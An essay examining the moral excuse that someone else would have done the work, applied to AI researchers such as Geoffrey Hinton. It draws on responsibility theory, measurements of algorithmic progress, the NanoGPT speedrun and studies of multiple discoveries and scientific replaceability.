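# Incremental contribution and the "someone else would do it" excuse in AI research

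## What the excuse says and which arguments it contains

The replacement excuse is the claim that an act is less wrong, or not wrong at all, because someone else would otherwise have done it. Officials, engineers and scientists use it to defend work they suspect does harm. It comes easily to people in artificial intelligence (AI) research because many people contribute to the field's progress, and some of them fear where it is heading.

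Geoffrey Hinton helped develop backpropagation, the procedure by which almost all neural networks learn, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for foundational work on machine learning. When he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Prakash, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, 2023). In December 2025 an interviewer asked him whether he felt responsible for pushing humanity into a dangerous situation. He said that science would have lost a lot of time without a Newton or an Einstein, but "If I hadn't been around, things might have been delayed a week or two" (TMTPost, *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, 2025).

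In the same interview, Hinton distinguished between two kinds of regret. He said he has no guilty regret, which comes from doing something while knowing it was wrong. He does feel regret in hindsight, because AI is coming faster than he expected and people may not have enough time to work out how to coexist with it. He would still do the same again with only the knowledge he had then. He had made the same distinction a year earlier at a press conference in Stockholm, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024).

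Hinton's two defences differ slightly. In 2023 he said someone else would have done the work, but not how soon. In 2025 he estimated the delay at a week or two, which is more than nothing. He gave no calculation for this guess about his own importance, and he had reason both to be modest and to want consolation.

### Basic concepts

The counterfactual difference an act makes is the difference between what happens given the act and what would have happened without it. A marginal contribution is what one more contribution adds, given all the others. Suppose a bakery employs ten bakers and the tenth raises output by 20 loaves a day, which is her marginal contribution. If she quits and the owner needs three days to find someone just as good, the bakery loses 60 loaves in total. If her leaving leads two colleagues to quit as well, the bakery may lose more loaves than she baked herself.

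The same contrast holds for harm. Let H stand for the total harm:

- marginal contribution = H(everyone works) − H(everyone else works exactly as before, without me)
- counterfactual difference = H(everyone works) − H(whatever the others would really do without me)

Only the second line accounts for replacements, imitators and people who change their minds. A person's replaceability is how fully, how soon and how well others would do their work if they didn't. Someone who is highly replaceable can make a large marginal contribution but only a small counterfactual difference.

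A person is pivotal when their choice alone decides whether the outcome occurs. If a committee of seven passes a motion by four votes to three, each of the four is pivotal, because the motion would have failed if any one of them had switched. If it passes by five to two, nobody is pivotal, even though the five together passed it.

Excuses also differ from justifications, a distinction that the philosopher J. L. Austin made familiar in the 1950s. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that what happened was bad but denies that it was their fault, as when a father who is an hour late to collect his daughter says that his train broke down. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies having done wrong, as when the father says that he stopped to pull a cyclist out of a ditch. "Someone else would have done it" fits neither category well, because the speaker usually acted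 freely and with a clear head, and does not claim that the act was good.

The excuse has a different use in each tense. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is a reply to blame, which depends on what a person did with the knowledge available at the time. People use "If I don't do it, someone else will" to decide what to do now, and it needs fresh evidence each time. For example, a nurse who gives the wrong dose because the factory misprinted the label may deserve no blame, but she still has every reason to check the next bottle.

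### Four arguments in one sentence

People who give the replacement excuse may have any of four arguments in mind, and they switch between them. In 2025, for example, Hinton first said that many people had developed AI, then that his own absence would have caused only a short delay. The four arguments depend on different facts and different moral principles.

"My part is too small to matter":

1. My work adds very little to AI progress, given everything that others add. (Factual)
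2. An addition so small makes nobody noticeably worse off. (Factual)
3. If an act makes nobody noticeably worse off, it is not wrong on account of a harm that many such acts produce together. (Moral)
4. So my work is not wrong on account of the harm that AI does.

This argument does not assume that someone else would do the work, so it would apply even to an irreplaceable researcher whose share was small enough. The step from premise 1 to premise 2 is also weaker than it looks, because a small fraction of a very large harm can be large.

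"Someone else would do it":

1. If I did not do this work, someone else would do it, about as soon and about as well. (Factual)
2. My staying away would have no other effect that matters, such as persuading colleagues to stay away too. (Factual)
3. So the harm would be about the same without me. (Follows from 1 and 2)
4. A person does no wrong by causing a harm that would be about the same without him or her. (Moral)
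5. So I do no wrong by doing this work.

Here the size of the contribution is irrelevant. Even a great discovery would count, so long as a rival was about to make it. Hinton's recollections do not all support premise 1. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), which the Nobel Prize organisation published, he recalls that almost everybody in computer science once thought neural networks were nonsense, and that people in AI basically refused to let their journals publish such work. With so few people believing in the field, few could have done the work in his place. He also says that neither he nor his collaborator Terry Sejnowski would have had the theory of the Boltzmann machine without the other. The Boltzmann machine is an early network that learns from examples, and it was part of the work for which he won the prize. His account suggests that both of them were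 necessary to the partnership, but it leaves open whether a third person would have found the same theory, or whether the field would have reached the same point another way.

"It will happen anyway":

1. The technology will arrive whatever any person or group decides. (Factual)
2. Nobody does wrong by taking part in what nobody can prevent. (Moral)
3. So nobody does wrong by taking part in building it.

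Premise 1, the inevitability claim, is much stronger than the claim that one person has a substitute. A bus company can replace any driver who calls in sick, but if all the drivers strike, the buses stop. Likewise, each researcher might be replaceable even though the whole body of researchers is not. The claim also needs to specify what is inevitable. Hinton told the BBC in January 2026 that AI would have come about without him, but also that catastrophe is not inevitable, since people still have many choices about how to build AI. The Greek outlet Newsbomb reported both remarks in *Ο «νονός της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης» αποκαλύπτει ότι φοβάται αυτό που δημιούργησε*. The remarks are consistent, but the second removes most of the comfort that anyone still building AI could take from the first.

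The moral premise can be challenged even if the factual claims are true. John Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford, describes a part of morality that concerns a person's own participation in wrongdoing. It requires people not to be implicated in wrongs that they cannot prevent and that others will commit anyway. On such a view, the fact that a wrong is inevitable does not settle whether to take part in it.

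"Someone worse would do it":

1. If I do not do this work, someone less careful will. (Factual)
2. The harm would then be greater. (Factual)
3. Doing harmful work is permissible, and perhaps right, when it leaves less harm than there would otherwise be. (Moral)
4. So my doing this work is permissible, and perhaps right.

The argument that the work would go worse in other hands is a justification and should be tested as one. Hinton's 2023 remark that Google would be a lot more careful with AI products than Microsoft could be used to support it. The argument assumes that it matters who does the work, so it conflicts with the claim that someone else would do it equally well. A researcher who makes both arguments has to give one up.

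### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the difficulty that makes such defences attractive, which he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Two usual responses are to hold the person at the top responsible or to hold the whole body responsible. Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility, and he defended a personal account with a causal and a volitional criterion, each with its own family of excuses. On this account, an individual is responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions were a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

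Thompson returned to the subject decades later in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), where he called the replacement excuse "the excuse from alternative cause". He concedes that its factual premise, that someone else would have done it, is true more often in organisations than in private life, because organisations can replace one person with another. But he objects that if the excuse worked, nobody would be responsible for some harms that people freely cause. Suppose Ann writes a piece of harmful software that Ben or Carla would have written if she had refused. If Ann is excused because Ben would have written it, then Ben, had he written it, could have been excused by pointing to Carla, and Carla by pointing to Ann.

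Thompson therefore loosens the test for causation. Under the ordinary test, an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. His amended version, which he takes from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. He offers it for overdetermination, where two or more sufficient causes operate at once. A stand-in who never acts is a case of pre-emption, which raises separate puzzles.

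A defender of the excuse could accept Thompson's conclusion and say that nobody is to blame in these cases. But then any group could clear its members of blame for anything by keeping a replacement ready. Still, Thompson's argument concerns responsibility for what somebody has done. It does not show that Ann's refusal would have achieved anything, and someone deciding whether to take a job may reasonably want to know whether refusing would make a difference.

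Thompson advises describing outcomes more narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but particular people did fail to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, no single person is responsible for "advanced AI", but a few people may be responsible for releasing one model without a particular safety test. Thompson admits that this can still leave some harm unaccounted for, because an organisation can do more damage than its members could reasonably answer for individually. He proposes giving named overseers the duty of finding and correcting faults in how the organisation works, so that someone can be held to account next time. This is harder in AI research than in the cases he had in mind, because no one has the authority to appoint overseers for a field spread over rival companies, universities and countries.

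The 1980 article also discusses the reply that someone else would have done worse. According to unsigned student notes on the article, Wikisum's *Thompson*, its example is Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep out a successor who might do more evil. Thompson thought, according to the notes, the alternative-cause excuse could become acceptable when paired with a justification of this kind.

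### Which harms, and who could have foreseen them

All of these arguments assume there is a harm. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton divides the dangers in two. The nearer ones come mainly from people misusing AI, and include fake videos that corrupt elections, cyberattacks, engineered viruses, and job losses whose gains go to the rich. These harms are already partly visible. The more distant danger is that systems more intelligent than people take over. Hinton says "we really don't know" about that one, and he calls people who are certain of either outcome crazy.

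Hinton also expects benefits to set against these harms, for instance in medicine and education. According to TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*, he told the Guardian that he is no "doomer", though humanity might have been better off never developing AI. The moral question is therefore what a contributor is responsible for if the harm is real and they could have foreseen it.

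A researcher who could not have foreseen the harm doesn't need to argue that someone else would have done the work. This defence of ignorance falls under Thompson's volitional criterion, and it is Hinton's main defence. He told TMTPost that he had thought AI would be mainly good and "wasn't very aware of the risks, and so I don't feel guilty". When he argued that someone else would have done the work a week or two later, he said only that he did not feel "that guilty". The weaker claim seems right, because replaceability can at best reduce the blame, whereas ignorance removes it if the defence holds.

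Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Someone who could not have predicted a particular accident still has no excuse if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. How much care to demand depends partly on how much is at stake for society, which may be a great deal in AI research.

Much of the record supports Hinton. In MIT Technology Review's *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he's now scared of the tech* (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. According to Prakash, he had until recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years. In Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he recalls that a few people believed machines could get smarter than humans, but that most, like him, thought it "way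 off".

Other evidence, some of it from Hinton himself, points the other way. In the Nobel interview he notes that Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, had implied in the early 1950s that people would be finished once machines outgrew them. Hinton says he always took superintelligence to be far off, something to "worry about later", so he had considered the possibility but thought it distant. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* (Hasnain, 2023) quotes a New York Times passage about how Hinton used to respond when people asked how he could work on potentially dangerous technology. He would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American atomic bomb project: when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. The passage does not specify which dangers the questioners meant, and military uses are as likely as superintelligence.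 Still, his answer shows that he had heard of some risk.

The defence is strong for his work in the 1980s, when neural networks could do very little. It weakens over his decade at Google, as the systems improve, and a researcher who joins the field in 2026 can hardly use it at all. Such a researcher may sincerely believe that the warnings are mistaken, but that is a disagreement about evidence, and it is only as sound as the reasons for it.

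## How AI progress adds up from many contributions

The argument "my part is too small to matter" assumes that one researcher's work adds very little to AI progress, given everything that others add. People often support this by claiming that most contributions are small and that no single discovery is decisive. The first claim could be true without the second, since AI may have advanced through a few very large steps in which the typical researcher had no part. Testing either claim requires a way to measure how much a contribution advances the field.

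### How researchers measure an efficiency gain

A language model learns by predicting text, and its loss is a number that falls as its predictions improve. Researchers measure the computation used in training in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. An efficiency gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If the old method takes 1,000 hours to reach a given loss and the new one takes 500 hours on the same machine, the gain is 2x.

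In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define the gain from a new training method as a function f(C), where training with the new method on C/f(C) computation gives the same performance as training with the old method on C. They use a function because a method may save little computation in a small training run and a great deal in a large one.

Independent gains multiply, so a method that saves 2x and another that saves 3x should together save 6x. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each method gets a share of the total. The first gets ln 2 / ln 6, or 39%, and the second gets 61%.

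Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from hundreds of published language models, that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. About fourteen doublings could have produced that gain, and so could a hundred improvements of 10.5% each. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find out which is closer to what happened.

### Two large changes among many small ones

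Their first experiments were ablations, which test a system's components by replacing them one at a time. They replaced components of a small Transformer with alternatives, including older ones, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, and this one had 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns).

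No single change gave a twofold gain. The largest gain, 87%, came from normalising the numbers before each layer rather than after it. A modern optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters during training, gave 67% over a simpler one. A newer way of encoding word order gave 44%, a newer activation function gave 17%, and the schedule for slowing down learning made a difference of less than 5%.

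The results so far fit the picture of many small steps, but the separate gains do not multiply to the measured total. Multiplying all the separate estimates, including the one for the switch to the Transformer from the older network type before it, predicts a gain of 21.7x. Gundlach and colleagues measured only 7.9x when they compared the complete modern system with the complete old one. They suggest that a Model T engine might similarly run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Testing parts one by one would then exaggerate what each of them added.

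The result is relevant to the excuse because an ablation measures a marginal contribution. Suppose two people carry a piano upstairs, and neither could lift it alone. If either leaves, the piano stays where it is, so each has a marginal contribution of one whole piano, although together they moved only one. Likewise, a researcher may deserve a small share of the credit for a result that would have been much worse without her. The excuse depends on her adding little to what everyone else does, and a small share of the credit doesn't show that.

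The second set of experiments tested whether gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters, and also LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which dominated language modelling before the Transformer. To the best results of each type they fitted a curve:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the part of the loss that they estimate no model can remove, and A is a constant. A larger α means extra computation helps more. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two curves equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in computation nearly doubles it. A Transformer with four components reverted to older versions had an α of 0.089, close to that of the modern one, so those later refinements reduce the computation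 needed by roughly the same factor at any scale.

Another change that mattered more at scale was a new rule for dividing extra computation between training a larger model and training on more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of it into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and they trained a model, Chinchilla, that way. Later researchers traced the Kaplan team's result partly to its small test models and the way it counted parameters, so some of the gain from the new rule came from correcting a mistake.

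Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the training budget they give for a notable model in 2023. At that size, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352x gain, the Chinchilla rebalancing gives 3.7x, and everything else they counted gives 2.6x. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total, and the move to Transformers alone makes up 72%.

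If these figures are roughly right, AI progress in this period did include decisive steps. But the figures rest on a long extrapolation. Ho, whose estimate the experiments were meant to explain, reviewed an earlier version of the work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He found the idea of scale-dependent gains plausible but objected to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude" from LSTM runs that all used less than 10^17 FLOPs.

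Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% while holding the measured results at 10^16 FLOPs fixed. The total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, and a cruder version of the test gave a range of 17x to 2.16 million x. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing still accounted for most of the progress each time, so the ranking is much more certain than the total. The ranking could also be wrong if the LSTMs were poorly tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap between the two. It is also unclear which developers followed Kaplan's advice, and those who didn't had nothing to gain from its correction.

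The reconstruction also falls short of Ho's 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. That gap might come from better data or from many small inventions that nobody tested. Even if small inventions accounted for the whole gap, the two large changes would still make up about 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

Every model in these experiments learned from the same collection of text, so they could not show how much better data contributes. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported an experiment that combined representative training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOPs, better data gave a gain of 12.0x and better recipes gave 3.7x. Much of the data work consisted of collecting more of the web and filtering it more cleverly, which looks more like steady engineering than a single discovery. The experiment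 could not measure the gain from introducing the Transformer, which was already in use by 2019. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* also predicts that careful filtering will matter less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text.

### A contest with a public record of every step

Individual contributions to large models are hard to trace because companies keep much of their work secret. They are easier to trace in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest whose rules are set out in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024). Contestants use eight H100 AI chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. They must leave the training text unchanged but may alter almost anything else. Each new record builds on the code of the last one.

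METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied the contest in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. METR used an AI coding tool to help classify each record by how original its idea was and where it came from.

Shallow and moderate ideas produced about 21x of the 31x speedup. A shallow idea might be installing a newer version of a software library or changing one setting, while a moderate one takes some expertise to adapt. Because speedups multiply, this leaves roughly 1.5x for deep ideas and breakthroughs. On a logarithmic scale, 21x is about 89% of the total. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, two large changes accounted for almost exactly that share.

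The two results don't contradict each other. The speedrun began in 2024 with a Transformer, after the largest step had been taken. Most of its speedup also came from ideas developed outside the contest, so a record set in an afternoon may depend on years of other people's work. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7x speedup, adapted ideas gave 3.0x, and ideas invented within the contest gave 1.6x. On a logarithmic scale, direct imports account for a little over half of the total speedup.

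METR adds that the record contains only successes, so nobody can tell how many attempts failed, and that results from a small model may not carry over to a large one. Some do, such as Muon, an optimizer from the speedrun that the developers of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted. Andrej Karpathy, whose code the contest grew out of, wrote in January 2026 that training a model to the level of GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 in 2019 and now cost about $73. He said many of the latest improvements in his own project came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison, 2026).

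### What share does one record have?

Since each record starts from the last, every record's share of the progress follows from the published times:

share = ln(old time / new time) / ln(first time / latest time)

The shares add up to 100%, apart from small distortions when the organisers changed how they timed runs. In May 2026 the record was 81.2 seconds, so the denominator is ln(2,700 / 81.2), or about 3.50. The Muon record cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, so its share is ln(31.4 / 24.9) / 3.50, or about 6.6%.

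The table gives the same calculation for a selection of records.

| Change | Time before | Time after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer encoding of word order, tuned learning rate | 45 min | 31.4 min | 10.3% |
| Muon optimizer | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 6.6% |
| Upgrade of a software library | 13.1 min | 12.0 min | 2.5% |
| Switch to a newly released attention library | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 10.2% |
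| One setting lowered from 30 to 15 | 3.57 min | 3.4 min | 1.4% |
| Adjustable correction to attention | 81.8 s | 81.2 s | 0.2% |

A Yale student who writes as djdumpling set the last of these records with two classmates. They tried a couple of dozen ideas from research papers and conversations with AI models, and most made the training worse. The one that worked, from a recent paper, removes from the attention mechanism's output some information about each word that the network already holds elsewhere. When they applied this correction at full strength, every trial narrowly missed the target loss. They then had the network learn how strongly to apply it in each place, which added 36 adjustable numbers and let them cut 30 of 1,440 training steps. The change took about 15 lines of code and saved 0.6 seconds.

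This seems to strongly support someone who says their part is too small. If the progress were split equally among the more than eighty records, each would account for about 1.2%, and the students contributed a sixth of that. Other contestants have made similarly small gains. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes from 2025, each with an estimated saving of between half a second and four seconds.

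The shares also depend on choices about how to measure progress and assign credit. Measured in seconds, the students' record is only 0.02% of the time saved since the start, because the early contestants had far more time to save. The formula also gives the switch to an attention library a larger share than the invention of Muon, although METR classes Muon as a breakthrough and the switch as essentially a migration to other people's software, and it gives no share to the team that wrote the library. Two later records came from improvements to Muon and to the way the chips divide its work. Counting them as part of Muon's contribution raises its share from 6.6% to 14%.

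Contributors' shares of the progress are far less equal than those of individual records. The contest had dozens of contributors, most of whom made small improvements, but Jordan's name is on all nine records that cut the time from 45 minutes to 7.8, some of them with collaborators. Those nine records account for half of the logarithmic progress up to May 2026. He had the advantage of starting early, when many known techniques had not yet been tried.

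Muon also built on earlier work. According to Jordan, it grew out of an earlier contest in image recognition and is related to Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018. It relies on a fast approximation that dates back to a 1933 paper by the mathematician Günther Schulz. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had suggested using that approximation with Shampoo, and Bernstein sent Jordan a draft of their paper. Without it, Jordan writes, Muon would have been too slow to be useful.

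### The ancestors of the Transformer

The Transformer has a similar history on a larger scale. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They said they had contributed equally and listed their names in random order. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed building the network on attention alone, Noam Shazeer proposed the form of attention it uses, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models. The other four wrote code, tested variants and improved the results.

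Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention to machine translation in 2014, as a way for a network to draw on every word of the original sentence while it produces each word of the translation. They added it to a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time. "Attention Is All You Need", a later paper by eight researchers, removed the recurrence and kept the attention, so the network could process all the words of a training text at once.

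The first Transformers also used shortcut connections between layers, which came from research on image recognition, and the Adam optimiser, developed by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba. Layer normalisation came from a 2016 paper by Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton also co-invented dropout, which the first Transformers used to reduce overfitting. His guess that AI would have arrived a week or two later without him therefore has to cover more than his work in the 1980s.

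The Transformer drew on so much earlier work that no single person can claim it as their own, but it may still have been a very large step. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that it made up 72% of the logarithmic gain, an equal split among its eight authors would give each of them 9%, before any credit goes to earlier researchers such as Bahdanau or Hinton. That is more than Muon's share of the gain in a hobby contest, and it applies to worldwide progress in language models over eleven years. Someone with that share could hardly say their contribution was too small to matter.

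### Computing power and the people behind it

AI has become more capable partly through better methods and partly through more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1x a year, and their own reconstruction puts the growth in efficiency at about 2.1x a year. Multiplying the two gives a yearly growth of about 8.6x in what researchers call effective compute. Computing power accounts for roughly two-thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Researchers therefore share credit for AI progress with chip designers, data-centre builders and the investors who pay for both.

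Much of the remaining third also depends on computing power, because the largest efficiency gains appear only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods might have improved by only about 20x over the whole period for a developer who had stayed at 10^16 FLOPs, less than the 32x they expect from ten years of better hardware. On this view, much of the progress that seems to come from many new ideas comes from a few old ones, which yield larger gains as companies train ever larger models.

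Ho doubts that this explains everything. He notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. Better methods also helped the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 train with far less computation. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI reports that the model's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But the innovations that helped DeepSeek most were ones that work best at scale.

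Ideas still matter, because ideas and computing power each make the other more useful. With an LSTM, developers in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times as much computation to match an early Transformer. Without the growth in computing power, the Transformer would have been a much smaller improvement.

Measures of efficiency also leave out some important work. A change may save no computation and still determine whether a large training run finishes or breaks down halfway. An engineer's work to keep ten thousand chips running together, for example, may not count as an efficiency gain. Gundlach and colleagues note that some techniques with small measured gains make training much more stable. Their measure also excludes methods that make a trained model more useful, such as teaching it to follow instructions, and their study ends before the recent advances in reasoning.

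Larger models have also brought larger teams. OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 had six authors, and its 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000. If they split the credit equally, each would get about 0.03% of the credit for one model. Author lists are only a rough guide to team size, since companies differ in whom they include and a long list may cover safety testing and management as well as research. But they show that far more people contribute to a frontier model than to a typical scientific discovery.

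### What remains of the premise

Most people who work on AI account for a very small share of its progress, and many of their improvements are small even by the standards of their own project. But the field's progress probably did include some decisive steps, at least in language models between 2012 and 2023. A few people also account for far more than a typical share, so they can't use the excuse that their contribution is small.

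A researcher may not know in advance whether her contribution will be major or minor. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefits grow with scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment, and that some methods might even hurt a small model but help a large one. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the Transformer as a system for translating English into German and French. Its eight writers could not have known when they submitted it how much they would contribute to later progress, and someone testing a new training method today cannot know this either. She can say that most such methods turn out to be minor, but if she joined a frontier lab hoping to find an important one, she cannot also excuse her work by assuming it will be too small to matter.

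## Would someone else have done it?

The claim that someone else would have done the work leaves out how soon and how well they would have done it, and replaceability depends on those too. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed until Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported the same results in 1900. Because so few people read Mendel during those 34 years, the case comes close to showing how much later the discovery would have come without him.

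A formula keeps the three parts separate. Suppose a piece of work has an effect of h a year for T years. Let p be the probability that someone else would do it, d the delay in years, and q the quality of the substitute's version as a fraction of the original. The expected counterfactual difference is then:

h × [T − p × q × (T − d)]

If the substitute is certain to appear and just as good, p and q are both 1 and the formula reduces to h × d. The person then makes a difference only through the delay, which Hinton guessed was a week or two.

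A training method might save a company $100 million a year for ten years. If a rival would certainly have found an equally good method six months later, the inventor made a difference of $50 million, or 5% of the total. If the rival had only a 90% chance of finding a substitute by then, and it would have worked 90% as well, the difference rises to about $230 million, or 23%. Small doubts about whether a substitute would appear and how well it would work can matter more than the delay. This calculation is crude because it assumes a constant effect each year, whereas a delay to one AI discovery may also delay others that build on it.

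### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for instance, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. According to *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's theory, he believed that a culture makes inventions inevitable by supplying the materials and concepts they need.

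Robert Merton, who founded the sociology of science, collected 264 such cases in 1961 and went further, hypothesising that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), meaning that more than one person makes them or would have done. On this view, when a discovery has only one discoverer, it is usually because rivals stopped pursuing it once they heard that somebody had the answer. As the historian Brooke summarises the argument, scientists' anxiety about coming first suggests that they know others are close behind.

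A discovery whose rivals gave up looks the same in the historical record as one that had no rivals. A list of multiples also leaves out the problems that many people worked on and nobody solved. Merton (1963), the best-known defender of the idea that discoveries are inevitable, acknowledged in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that nobody knows how many scientists, and of what ability, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. If funders support fewer of them, he wrote, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval".

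In a simple model, many scientists search independently, luck decides who succeeds, and an average of μ of them would solve any given problem. The number of solvers then follows a Poisson distribution. If one scientist stayed away, the chance that somebody else would solve the problem is about 1 − e^(−μ), which is 63% when μ is 1 and 95% when μ is 3. To use the excuse, a scientist would need some idea of μ for her own problem.

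Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for multiples, which are discoveries made independently more than once. They counted papers as the same discovery if the papers independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later researchers cited the new papers instead of the old one. They agree with Merton that discoveries arise from their historical context rather than from individual genius. But the number of discoverers per discovery had a long tail that did not fit a Poisson distribution, with a few discoveries having far more independent discoverers than the rest. We can therefore infer little about one person's work from an average for all of science. Their test may also overcount multiples, because two papers can displace the same older work without containing the same discovery.

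Merton left a role for genius. He thought other people would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of people to do so. Hinton contributed to the Boltzmann machine, backpropagation, dropout and layer normalisation, so replacing him might have taken four or five people working in different places and years.

Backpropagation is a good example of a multiple. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974, and Yann LeCun and David Parker each described a version in 1985. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published theirs in 1986. This is about as strong as evidence for Hinton's excuse could be, but the early versions had little influence on neural network research, and the 1986 paper made the method widely known. Merton noted that science often overlooks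 a discovery until somebody makes it again, so later discoverers are not superfluous. It is harder to say who else would have persuaded the field to use backpropagation, and when.

### Teams that lost the race to publish

Proteins allow a cleaner test, because every team that studies a protein is looking for the same structure. Scientists must upload a structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish, and the archive usually keeps it confidential for two to six months. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the upload and release dates to find teams that had finished work on a protein before a rival's version became public. The losing team had done the work independently, so it would very probably have published first if the winner had not existed.

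In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine uploaded the structure of an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University uploaded the same structure a week later. The Irvine version became public in June and the Leiden version in August. The Leiden team wrote that Irvine's arrangement of the two proteins was "essentially identical" to its own. Without Irvine's work, almost the same result would have become public about two months later.

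The losers' work was generally almost as good. Their data had an average resolution of 2.33 ångströms, compared with 2.32 for the winners (lower is better). Their papers received 21% fewer citations, but Hill and Stein attribute most of that gap to the less prestigious journals that accepted them.

These cases fit the excuse, but they are rare. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races, involving only about 5% of the 67,297 projects in their data. The true share of replaceable projects must be higher, since a rival might have started later or given up before uploading anything. Still, most teams had no rival close behind. Scientists also seem to overestimate how close their rivals are. The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed guessed, on average, that a paper had a 27% chance of losing such a race between submission and publication. The real figure was 3%. The biologists were worried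 about credit, but the excuse rests on the same belief that rivals are close behind.

Important work attracted more competition. Projects in races averaged 26 citations within five years, compared with 17 for other projects. If AI research is similar, the people who do the most consequential work may be the easiest to replace. But Hill and Stein warn that structural biology is unusual because each question has one right answer. AI researchers can often reach the same performance by different routes, so a substitute might have solved the same problem with a different method, and later work would have built on that method instead.

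### Fields that lost a leading scientist

Researchers can also study replaceability by looking at what happens after someone is gone. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared the small fields these scientists had worked in with similar fields whose leading scientists had survived.

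After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than the comparison predicted. Everyone else published 8.6% more, and after five years this increase fully offset the collaborators' decline. Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the field before. They addressed its central topics but drew on different literature. Their extra papers were disproportionately influential, and the number of their papers among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%.

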